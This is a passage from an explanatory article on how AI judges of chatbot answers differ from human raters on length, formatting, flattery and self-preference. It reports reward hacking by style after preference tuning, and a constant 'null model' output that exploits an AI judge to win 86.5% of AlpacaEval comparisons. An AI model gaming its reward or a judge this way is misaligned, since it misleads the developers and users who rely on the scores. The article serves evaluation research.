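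Hu and colleagues then used AdapAlpaca to measure how much of DPO's benefit came from length. They tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, which made their answers 39% to 45% longer.

| Tülu 2 size | AlpacaEval win rate, before and after DPO | Gain | AdapAlpaca win rate, before and after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.60% to 8.33% | 4.73 points | 5.84% to 9.04% | 3.20 points |
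| 13 billion | 4.35% to 10.82% | 6.47 points | 8.07% to 13.17% | 5.10 points |
| 70 billion | 7.34% to 15.67% | 8.33 points | 10.94% to 17.90% | 6.96 points |

With lengths matched, the gains in win rate shrank by 32%, 21% and 16%. These percentages understate the change because the shorter references are easier to beat, so every model starts from a higher win rate on AdapAlpaca. When win rates are this low, the same improvement in strength adds more points from a higher start. Odds account for the different starting points. DPO multiplied the smallest model's odds of winning by 2.4 on AlpacaEval and by 1.6 on AdapAlpaca. Measured in Bradley–Terry strength, the gains shrank by 47%, 44% and 33%.

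Between a third and a half of DPO's apparent improvement disappeared when the opponent's answers were about as long as DPO's. The lengths were only roughly matched, because two answers in the same length range can still differ by almost 200 words. GPT-4 Turbo was again the only judge.

### When correction removes something people value

If people like longer answers because they are more complete, a length correction removes a real advantage. Hu and colleagues have evidence that this happens. They recruited 25 people who worked in technology and knew language models well to compare several kinds of answer with AlpacaEval's ordinary baseline. The "enhanced" answers in the table came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic.

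| Model and type of answer | People | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 11.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 50.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5% | 56.5% | 42.6% |

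The raw win rate was closer to the human win rate than the length-controlled rate was in all six cases, and in three more with Qwen1.5-72B. Across the nine cases, the raw rate differed from the human rate by 3.9 points on average, and the length-controlled rate differed by 13.6. Controlling for length also changed the winner for both models' enhanced answers, which people preferred to the baseline.

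The judge favoured detailed answers about as much as these people did, so there was no excess preference for the correction to remove. Going from concise to detailed answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 51 points with people and 50 with the judge, and Llama 3's by about 40 with both.

However, this comparison is not a fair test of the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result for equally long answers, because the raters saw the answers at their real lengths. The raters' verdicts on AdapAlpaca's pairs, where lengths were roughly matched, are a fairer standard. Measured against them, the length-controlled win rate's average error falls from 13.6 points to 8.3. The correction was never off by more than 3.4 points for detailed answers, but it was off by about 20 points for Llama 3's and Qwen's concise answers. Even this standard is imperfect, because AdapAlpaca matches the reference's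 length to the tested answer's, while the regression estimates the result if the tested answer had the baseline's length.

Very short answers are a problem because the regression has no data on what the missing text would have contained. Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction attributed the losses to shortness and raised it to 25.9%. They therefore limited how much the regression can attribute to length, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

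The same correction improved the match with Arena but worsened the match with Hu's raters, probably because length varied for different reasons. Hu and colleagues varied length by asking a model for more or less detail, so the longer answers contained more. The leaderboard compared many different models, and the ones that lost the most places after correction were open models tuned with RLHF, whose developers may have been optimizing for AlpacaEval. The extra length in those models' answers was probably worth less to readers.

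The more informative answer is sometimes the wrong one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested AI judges on answers about images. In the original data, the less informative answer was correct in 32% of cases, and the judges were over 65% accurate. When that share rose to half, their accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Judges like these reward detail without checking it properly, and a hurried human rater might too.

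A correction meant to reproduce human win rates should therefore remove only the part of the judge's preference for length that exceeds the human raters' preference. One way would be to fit the same regression to human votes on the same pairs, subtract the human length effect from the judge's, and correct only for the difference.

### Whether newer judges still favour length

Ten of the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favoured longer answers more than people did, by amounts that varied widely. The table shows the excess in percentage points for six judges. The first column covers overall quality, averaged over the seven languages. The second covers English only, averaged over five criteria: overall quality, relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety.

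| Judge | Overall quality, all languages | All criteria, English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +10.2 | +14.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +8.4 | +10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +6.5 | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.4 | +9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.2 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5 | +2.5 | −4.4 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two judges that agreed best with people on average, had the smallest excess preference for longer answers of the six. In English, GPT-5 chose the longer answer less often than people did, so removing its preference for length would move its win rates further from people's. The study included none of the 2026 judges that Han and Kim compared with Arena's voters, so it can't show whether the excess has kept shrinking.

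Ties account for some of the excess. When an annotator called a tie on overall quality but the judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer answer about 70% of the time.

The gap also varies by language. In Hindi, annotators favoured the longer answer 86.7% of the time on overall quality, and the judges did so 6.4 percentage points less often. In Spanish, the judges favoured the longer answer 13.4 points more often than annotators did. The English answers came from older models and included summaries of news articles, so these differences may not be due to language alone.

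Length seems to matter less on technical questions. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) compared AI and human scores for answers about software projects. The AI judges scored answers under 100 words 4.85 points lower than people did, and answers of 100 to 300 words 1.16 points lower. Although the gap was smaller for the longer answers, length explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

*Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found a similarly weak relationship between length and an AI judge's scores, with correlations of at most 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of smaller models trained for the task, but did not score higher for it. Technical answers may give a judge more to check than open-ended ones do, which would make length less likely to affect its scores.

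## How much do formatting and tone explain?

Two answers of the same length can still differ in formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold text, and in tone, such as flattery, bluntness or the use of technical terms. As with length, these features explain disagreement between an AI judge and human raters only if the judge gives them more or less weight than people do.

### What Arena's voters respond to

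Arena's voters clearly respond to presentation. In August 2024, the site's developers introduced style control, a version of the ranking that adjusts for it, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, they added the stylistic differences between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

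Here *z* contains the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The weights γ measure how strongly each difference is associated with winning votes. The strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$ estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Suppose A beats B in 55% of votes, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.20. If A's style contributes 0.30, the remainder is −0.10, and A would win only 47.5% of votes if both models' answers had the same style.

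Adjusting the ranking for length and formatting moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small models, below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. Length had by far the largest effect, and Li and colleagues describe the effects of headings, bold text and lists as secondary.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added emojis and emotional tone to the style controls in Arena's ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each answer from very negative to very positive. With the added controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very positive answers beat them 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time.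 Arena suggests that some users who preferred very negative answers had asked for a harsh reply, for example by telling the chatbot to roast them.

A list can make an answer easier to use, and some features of style come with better content, so these results don't show that voters were fooled. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where showing the steps may make an answer both longer and more accurate. The regression would then attribute part of the gain in accuracy to style.

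To find out whether an AI judge gives too much weight to presentation, researchers need to change a response's presentation, keep its content fixed, and show the result to both the judge and human raters.

### The same edits, shown to people and models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would apply to both.

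For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the features, and three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness because those questions required technical knowledge. Four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) evaluated the same kinds of pairs.

The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. On individual pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 13% of the time.

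People preferred the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. People and the reward models disagreed on more than half the pairs. Given those rates, they would have disagreed on about 48% of pairs if the reward models' choices had been unrelated to people's, so the reward models predicted people's preferences no better than chance.

The reward models also chose the lengthened version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7%. Mikhailov and colleagues found that people often favour longer answers in ordinary comparisons, but in this test the added text was meant to contribute nothing new.

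GPT-4o made answers to opinionated questions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", more flattering by adding agreement and praise. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while the AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

The reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs, but these disagreements went in both directions about equally often, so the models chose the flattering answer only slightly less often than people did. When the AI judges disagreed with people, they mostly favoured the flattering answer.

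The effect of an AI judge's bias toward flattery depends on how many of the prompts contain a user's opinion. Suppose model A flatters users whenever they express an opinion, model B never does, and the two are otherwise equal. On prompts containing an opinion, A would win about 80% of comparisons with an AI judge and 50% with people. The judge would therefore overstate A's overall win rate by about 3 points if one prompt in ten contained an opinion, and by about 30 points if they all did.

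Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the reward models' preferences to their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Technical terms may often accompany expert answers, so a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves. People shown the same content with and without jargon usually preferred the version without it.

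The researchers then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which an answer with the added feature always lost. Disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. With 100 pairs per feature, these two increases could be due to chance, but training a model to reject something people like should increase disagreement somewhat.

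### When reformatting reverses a verdict

In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), Koo, Jung and colleagues at Yonsei University and Microsoft looked for features that AI judges weight differently from people, without deciding in advance what those features would be. They first used cases where human and AI verdicts disagreed to identify features that might explain the difference. They then took cases where the verdicts agreed, edited the answers to change one feature, and counted how often the judge reversed its decision.

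According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the first step used 1,830 unanimous mismatches from five public datasets. The article gives these average reversal rates:

| Feature of the rewritten answer | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
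| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The article also gives 28.6% as the average over all five features, but the rates in the table average 16%. GPT-4o, the only judge it names, reversed 39.4% of its verdicts when answers became comprehensive lists. In a separate test, changing the length reversed 36.6%. The low rates for jargon and narrative structure suggest that rewording alone rarely changes a verdict, so the list format itself probably had a large effect.

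But a reversal is not necessarily an error. The rates cover only the judges' decisions, and many human raters might also have changed their minds after reading the edited answers. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people preferred the more structured version about nine times out of ten. The researchers found the feature in the mismatches, which gives some reason to think that judges overvalue lists but doesn't show how much of the 39.4% is excess.

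Koo and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature, then subtracted it from the judge's verdict without retraining the judge. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts in preference caused by presentation.

Judges also differ greatly in how much they favour formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured style bias in five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown (the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists) over plain prose. By comparison, position bias (favouring an answer because of the order in which the answers appear) was at most 0.04. Judges that differ this much on style can't all match people's own preference for markdown. Two research teams that use different judges could therefore get different win rates for the same model because it writes in bullet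 points.

### Style against correctness

A judge that favors tidy answers does little harm if they are also correct. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when tidiness and correctness diverge. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts on which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4.

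Researchers first asked each judge for an overall preference and separate verdicts on five criteria, without saying how much weight to give each criterion. The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
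| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly favour style and completeness. Style scores correlated almost perfectly with the judge's verdicts, but this doesn't establish that style determined them. The same judge gave all the scores, so a good overall impression could have raised the score for style. The models also ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny text-prediction model, to versions of GPT-4, and stronger models tend to be better in most respects, which may be why correctness also correlated strongly with the verdicts.

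Their second experiment is more informative because they changed the answers directly. They made one kind of change at a time to all the answers from a model with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini judged each altered set against the usual baseline.

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
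| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The researchers introduced the factual errors by hand, for example by changing a claim that something always happens to a claim that it never does. GPT-4o mini penalized sarcasm about seven times as heavily as these errors. GPT-4o mini may have missed many of the errors, but either way, a model's win rate falls only a little if it often gets an important fact wrong.

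This is a serious weakness if the win rate is supposed to measure honesty. It doesn't prove that the judge differs from human raters, because nobody asked people to rate the altered answers. Most people would dislike a rude chatbot, and a rater without specialist knowledge could easily overlook one false statement in a long answer.

Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Arena's human ranking, but only 0.40 and 0.51 with HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. Arena's ranking had correlations of 0.68 and 0.65 with those tests. This could mean that the AI judge's preferences match correctness less closely than voters' do, but with only eight models the differences could easily be due to chance.

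### What preference tuning changed

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to measure progress without a judge. It combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, and all its questions have known answers. They used it to evaluate three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, before and after DPO.

| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | AI-judged win rate |
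|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 to 24.5 | 43.8 to 44.5 | 50.6 to 51.0 | 4.3% to 12.4% |
| Magpie | 23.6 to 21.8 | 36.6 to 38.5 | 43.9 to 48.9 | 18.0% to 40.8% |
| UltraChat | 23.2 to 21.4 | 41.4 to 39.4 | 47.9 to 48.5 | 9.2% to 13.8% |

After DPO, the AI-judged win rate rose by half for the UltraChat model, more than doubled for the Magpie model and nearly tripled for the Tülu model. Knowledge scores fell slightly in all three, but by more than the margin of error. The changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from chance, and only the Magpie model became much safer.

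The last column alone suggests a large improvement in alignment, but the other columns show a small improvement, and some results got worse. Feuer and colleagues describe the Magpie model's answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. They call this stylistic reward hacking, meaning that the model improves its score through style without a matching improvement in substance.

The paper's abstract goes further, saying that judges' preferences don't correlate with measures of knowledge, safety or instruction following. The DPO results support a narrower conclusion, that a rise in win rate can greatly exaggerate any gain in these areas. A model can also become more useful in ways these tests miss, such as by explaining the same facts more clearly. Human ratings of the three models before and after DPO would have shown whether people also found them improved.

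### A preference that sentence length doesn't explain

An AI judge can disagree with people about fiction even when the most obvious surface feature barely varies. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with stories by models that answer directly. People preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the AI judge.

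The clearest stylistic difference between the OpenAI models was sentence length, with GPT-5's sentences 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But this may not explain the judge's preference, because the stories by the two DeepSeek models hardly differed in sentence length and the judge still chose the reasoning model, R1, in 19 cases out of 20. It may have been responding to some other stylistic feature or to the stories' content.

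In earlier work, the same kind of judge had agreed well with people on the same scale of psychological depth, but that agreement didn't hold for stories by newer models. Correcting for known features wouldn't necessarily have fixed this, because a regression can adjust only for features that someone has thought to measure.

### A constant output with an 86.5% win rate

An AI-judged win rate can be high even when the answers contain nothing useful. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the user asks. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The best verified result for a real model at the time was 57.5%.

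Fixed responses that praised themselves or asked for a high rating had win rates below 1%, so a confident tone did not sway the judge. The successful text interfered with how the judge read the comparison. It exposed a security flaw rather than a preference for lists or flattery.

Controlling for length raised the null model's win rate by almost ten points, from a raw 76.9%, because its text was short. Dubois and colleagues had limited how much credit their correction could give to very short answers, but that limit didn't prevent the increase. The text worked even though it was written without access to AlpacaEval's prompts, so keeping them secret would not have stopped it. It also scored highly on Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench.

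AlpacaEval's ranking closely matched Arena's for models built to answer the question. The null model shows that a high score may not reflect human preferences when someone optimizes for the score itself. Human raters would have given it no wins, and anyone who read two of its answers would have noticed that they were identical. Zheng, Pang and colleagues warn that a cheater could use a language model to write responses that are harder to spot, and they call for benchmarks to add defences against cheating.

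## Do AI judges favour their own answers, and is that always an error?

Self-preference is the amount by which an AI judge favours its own answers, or those of related models, beyond what their quality warrants. A judge that picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons may be fair, because a flawless judge would do so just as often if that answer were better in 70% of them. If the answer is better in only 50%, the judge's self-preference is 20 percentage points. A judge can also favour itself while picking its own answer less than half the time. If it picks its own answer in 45% of comparisons but that answer is better in only 30%, its self-preference is 15 points.

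Real judges can also pick their own answers most of the time with little or no bias towards them. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reasoning model QwQ-32B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's in 93.0% of comparisons. But a panel of three models from other companies picked QwQ's answers in 92.4%, so the excess was only 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama's 52.3% of the time, while the panel picked them 54.5% of the time, so if anything Qwen undervalued its own answers.

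A judge can have an excess of zero and still make mistakes, because mistakes that favour its own answers can cancel out mistakes that count against them. The excess also depends on how quality is measured. Researchers have used human ratings, other AI judges and questions with checkable answers, and these different choices explain some of the conflicts between their results.

### Can a model identify its own text?

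*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examined whether models prefer their own text because they can identify it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to identify its own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

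The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both exceeded 90% accuracy, and the better a model became at identifying its summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing lengths or counting vowels, showed the same relationship. This suggests that recognition may cause preference, but the training also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which could have moved both the recognition and preference scores away from 50%. Panickssery and colleagues accept that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

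They had no human ratings of the pairs either. Instead, they inferred self-preference because the rates at which two models chose their own summaries over each other's added up to more than 100%. Suppose A picks its own summary over B's 60% of the time, and B picks its own over A's 55% of the time. Whatever the true win rates are, the amounts by which these figures exceed them add up to 15 points.

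However, a difference in skill can produce a total above 100% without any self-preference. Suppose A's summaries are better than B's 70% of the time, A judges perfectly, and B gets a random 30% of its verdicts wrong. A then prefers its own summaries 70% of the time and B prefers its own 42% of the time, for a total of 112%. The three models did differ greatly in reliability. GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of pairs when the summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 did so in 89%.

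### When the judge's own answer is wrong

When questions have checkable answers, researchers can tell whether a judge was right to prefer its own. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming. They called self-preference legitimate if the judge's answer was correct and the rival's was wrong, and harmful if the reverse was true.

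When the strongest judges favoured their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it picked its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions. Stronger models tended to pick their own answers in such cases more often than weaker models did.

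Both figures for Qwen can be true because it was rarely wrong. Suppose exactly one answer is correct in each of 100 comparisons, and Qwen wrote the correct one in 96. If it picks its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, it picks its own answer about 99.4 times and is right in 96.5% of those choices. Harmful self-preference adds only 3.4 points to its win rate.

The same tendency would distort the result far more if the two models were evenly matched. If each model were correct in half of the comparisons and the 86% rate still held, the judge would choose its own answer 93% of the time instead of 50%. The rate might change with a different opponent, but a high share of legitimate choices doesn't make a model safe to use as the judge when its own answers are being compared with those of a close competitor.

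### Bias or guesswork?

A judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't solve the problem. If it guesses between two answers, it will pick its own half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took comparisons that the judge's answer should have lost and replaced that answer with another model's, which should also have lost. They measured how much more probability the judge gave to its own answer than to the replacement.

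Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and both Chen teams. The judges supported other models' losing answers so much that only about a tenth of the measured self-preference remained. Only 51% of the earlier results were still statistically significant.

The control helps explain conflicting findings about model size. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models had less self-preference. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the excess was 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Chen, Wei and colleagues, however, found that stronger models were more likely to pick their own answers when those answers were wrong. The table shows the results when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval prompts. Each figure is the average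 probability that the judge gave to an inferior answer.

| Size of Qwen2.5 judge | Its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge chose almost at random, whoever had written the answer. Guessing gives a weak model a large excess because it awards 50% to answers that deserve much less. If the panel had given the smallest model's answers 8%, guessing alone would have produced an excess of 42 points. Larger judges were better at rejecting inferior answers, but they improved less with their own. The 32-billion-parameter model gave its own inferior answers more than twice as much probability as it gave other models'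 inferior answers.

Part of that remaining excess could reflect quality. A strong model's losing answer may be closer to the winning answer in quality than a weak model's, and a good judge would give it more support. This explanation is less likely because Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used replacements only from models of similar ability. On AlpacaEval, though, AI judges decided which answers were inferior, so errors in their verdicts would affect the results.

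The control also undermines the 2024 evidence on news summaries. GPT-4 seemed to be harder on its own work, giving its own inferior summaries a probability of 47% to 49% and other models' inferior summaries 67% to 70%. But GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and there were only 163 for GPT-4, so this is not strong evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own work either. The control doesn't affect the finding that GPT-4 could identify its own text.

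The studies also differ on whether reasoning helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning had mixed effects and tended to increase self-preference in Qwen models. Reasoning may help a judge solve the problem without reducing its bias towards its own answers.

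### Separating the judge's own model from its relatives

Human scores provide another way to account for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models. Three trained annotators scored every answer on criteria such as helpfulness and correctness, and the same nine models scored the answers too. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

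$$\text{judge's score} = \delta + \beta S + \gamma\,(\text{own answer}) + \lambda\,(\text{relative's answer}) + \text{error}$$

Here *S* is the average human score, δ is how generously the judge scores all models, and β is how closely its scores follow human scores. The bonus γ applies only to the judge's own answers, and λ only to answers by other models from the same family. For example, if people rate two answers at 0.5, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to an unrelated model's.

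Without δ, subtracting human scores from a lenient judge's scores would make the judge look biased towards itself. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, while Llama 3 8B gave its own a penalty. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The self-preference bonuses were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only about 0.02 apart. The bonuses were about that size too, so using one of these two models as the judge could erase the gap or double it.

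Noisy human scores may have exaggerated these results. Although all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, their agreement beyond chance was low, at 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If *S* misses some of the real difference in quality, the regression will attribute the rest to γ. A strong model would then seem to favour itself and a weak one to penalize itself, which is roughly what the study found. The results persisted when the researchers removed the weakest models' answers and when they replaced human scores with those of unrelated AI judges. Noise also doesn't easily explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of Claude v2, a weaker model.

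### Pairs of equal quality

A fair judge should have no reason to prefer its own answer to an equally good one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test for bias. Twenty models each answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, and the researchers counted a choice only if it stayed the same when the order of the two answers was reversed.

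For the baseline, each model also compared pairs of answers by other models. The researchers labelled one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the model picked it both times. Self-preference was the difference between the two rates.

| Judge | Picked its own answer | Picked the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
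| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Across all 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no difference.

These pairs may not have been as equal as the method requires. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 threshold. Yang and colleagues also chose hard cases and had three experts group answers of similar quality. The AI scores matched the experts' groups on whether a pair was equal 79.8% of the time.

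The baseline also does not always remove general preferences for style, though Yang and colleagues say it does. By their definition, each answer in a third-party pair takes a turn as the target, so a judge's preference for long answers cancels out of the baseline. The preference still affects comparisons between the judge's own answers and its rivals' if the judge's are longer. Such a judge would seem to favour itself even if it would like the same answer just as much from another model. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have preferred a style unlike its own.

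The negative result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the positive one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't necessarily conflict, because the models, prompts and standards of quality all differed. Han and Kim's three Anthropic judges didn't all favour Anthropic's models, so knowing which company made a judge isn't enough to tell which models it favours.

### How Arena's voters compare

*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026), published on 30 September, compares AI verdicts with votes by Arena's visitors. Its headline figure is that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This is a relative increase, so if voters picked a model's answers in 30% of its battles, the model would pick them in 51%, and if voters picked them in 40%, it would pick them in 68%.

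In Han and Kim's analysis of twelve judges and 1,460 English battles from 2026, most judges favoured their own responses and those of sibling models.

Because Arena uses human votes as the standard, its excess can include legitimate self-preference. The excess grows, for example, when a judge picks its own correct answer but the voter prefers a rival's pleasant but mistaken one. Chen, Wei and colleagues' results on checkable questions suggest this could happen often with strong judges, but Arena's prompts are more varied, so the legitimate share could be quite different.

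The judges agreed with each other much more often than with the voters. Even the judges' unanimous verdicts matched the voter's choice in only 60.6% of battles. Self-preference can't explain this unanimity, because at most two of the judges could have written the responses in any one battle. If two had, one of them chose the other's response over its own.

If each judge matched the voter 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict from twelve judges would match the vote about 99% of the time. The actual figure shows that the judges' disagreements with voters overlap heavily. Ding (2026) warns in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that models can agree because of a shared bias, a memorised rule of thumb or a preference for an answer's position. Adding judges would not remove errors they all share.

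But unusual votes may explain part of the overlap, as in Han and Kim's data. How ties were counted could matter too. In the 2025 votes that Han and Kim filtered, about 27% favoured neither answer. If the same was true of the votes on Arena's unanimous battles, and each such vote counted as a disagreement, voters who picked a winner would have agreed with the judges about 83% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because voters are likely to call fewer ties when one answer is clearly better.

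### Why a judge might prefer its own answers

The simplest cause of a judge favouring its own answers is a label saying who wrote them. Panickssery and colleagues told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On one of their two sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when another source had written it. The labels had no clear effect on the other set, or on Llama 2. Hiding the names prevents this, and most benchmarks already do so.

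A judge may also favour text that it can easily predict. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words the model assigns high probability. A model generates its answers from words it assigns high probability, so its own text will usually have low perplexity. A judge with this preference would also favour another writer's answer if it were equally predictable.

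Style seems to account for part of the effect. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two Llama models' answers in the same lively style. The excess fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Mahbub and Feng found in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that paraphrasing the whole answer could undo the improvement. They concluded that the judges were responding to meaning as well as wording.

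Meaning could matter because a model often makes the same mistake when judging as when writing. If it treats a wrong formula as correct, it will accept any solution that uses the formula, including its own. This would explain why disguising an answer's style doesn't always help, but it can't fully explain the preference. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used only replacements with the same mistake as the judge's answer, so some judges still preferred their own version.

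Their control also complicates Mahbub and Feng's result. On the same reading-comprehension questions, two of the three judges tested supported their own wrong answers less than they supported other models' wrong answers. Those judges had no self-preference to reduce, so a change in how often they picked their own wrong answers may have had another cause.

These explanations call for different remedies. Using a judge from another company removes the effect of a model predicting its own text, but the new judge may still favour the same style or make the same mistakes.

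### When the judge helped to train the model

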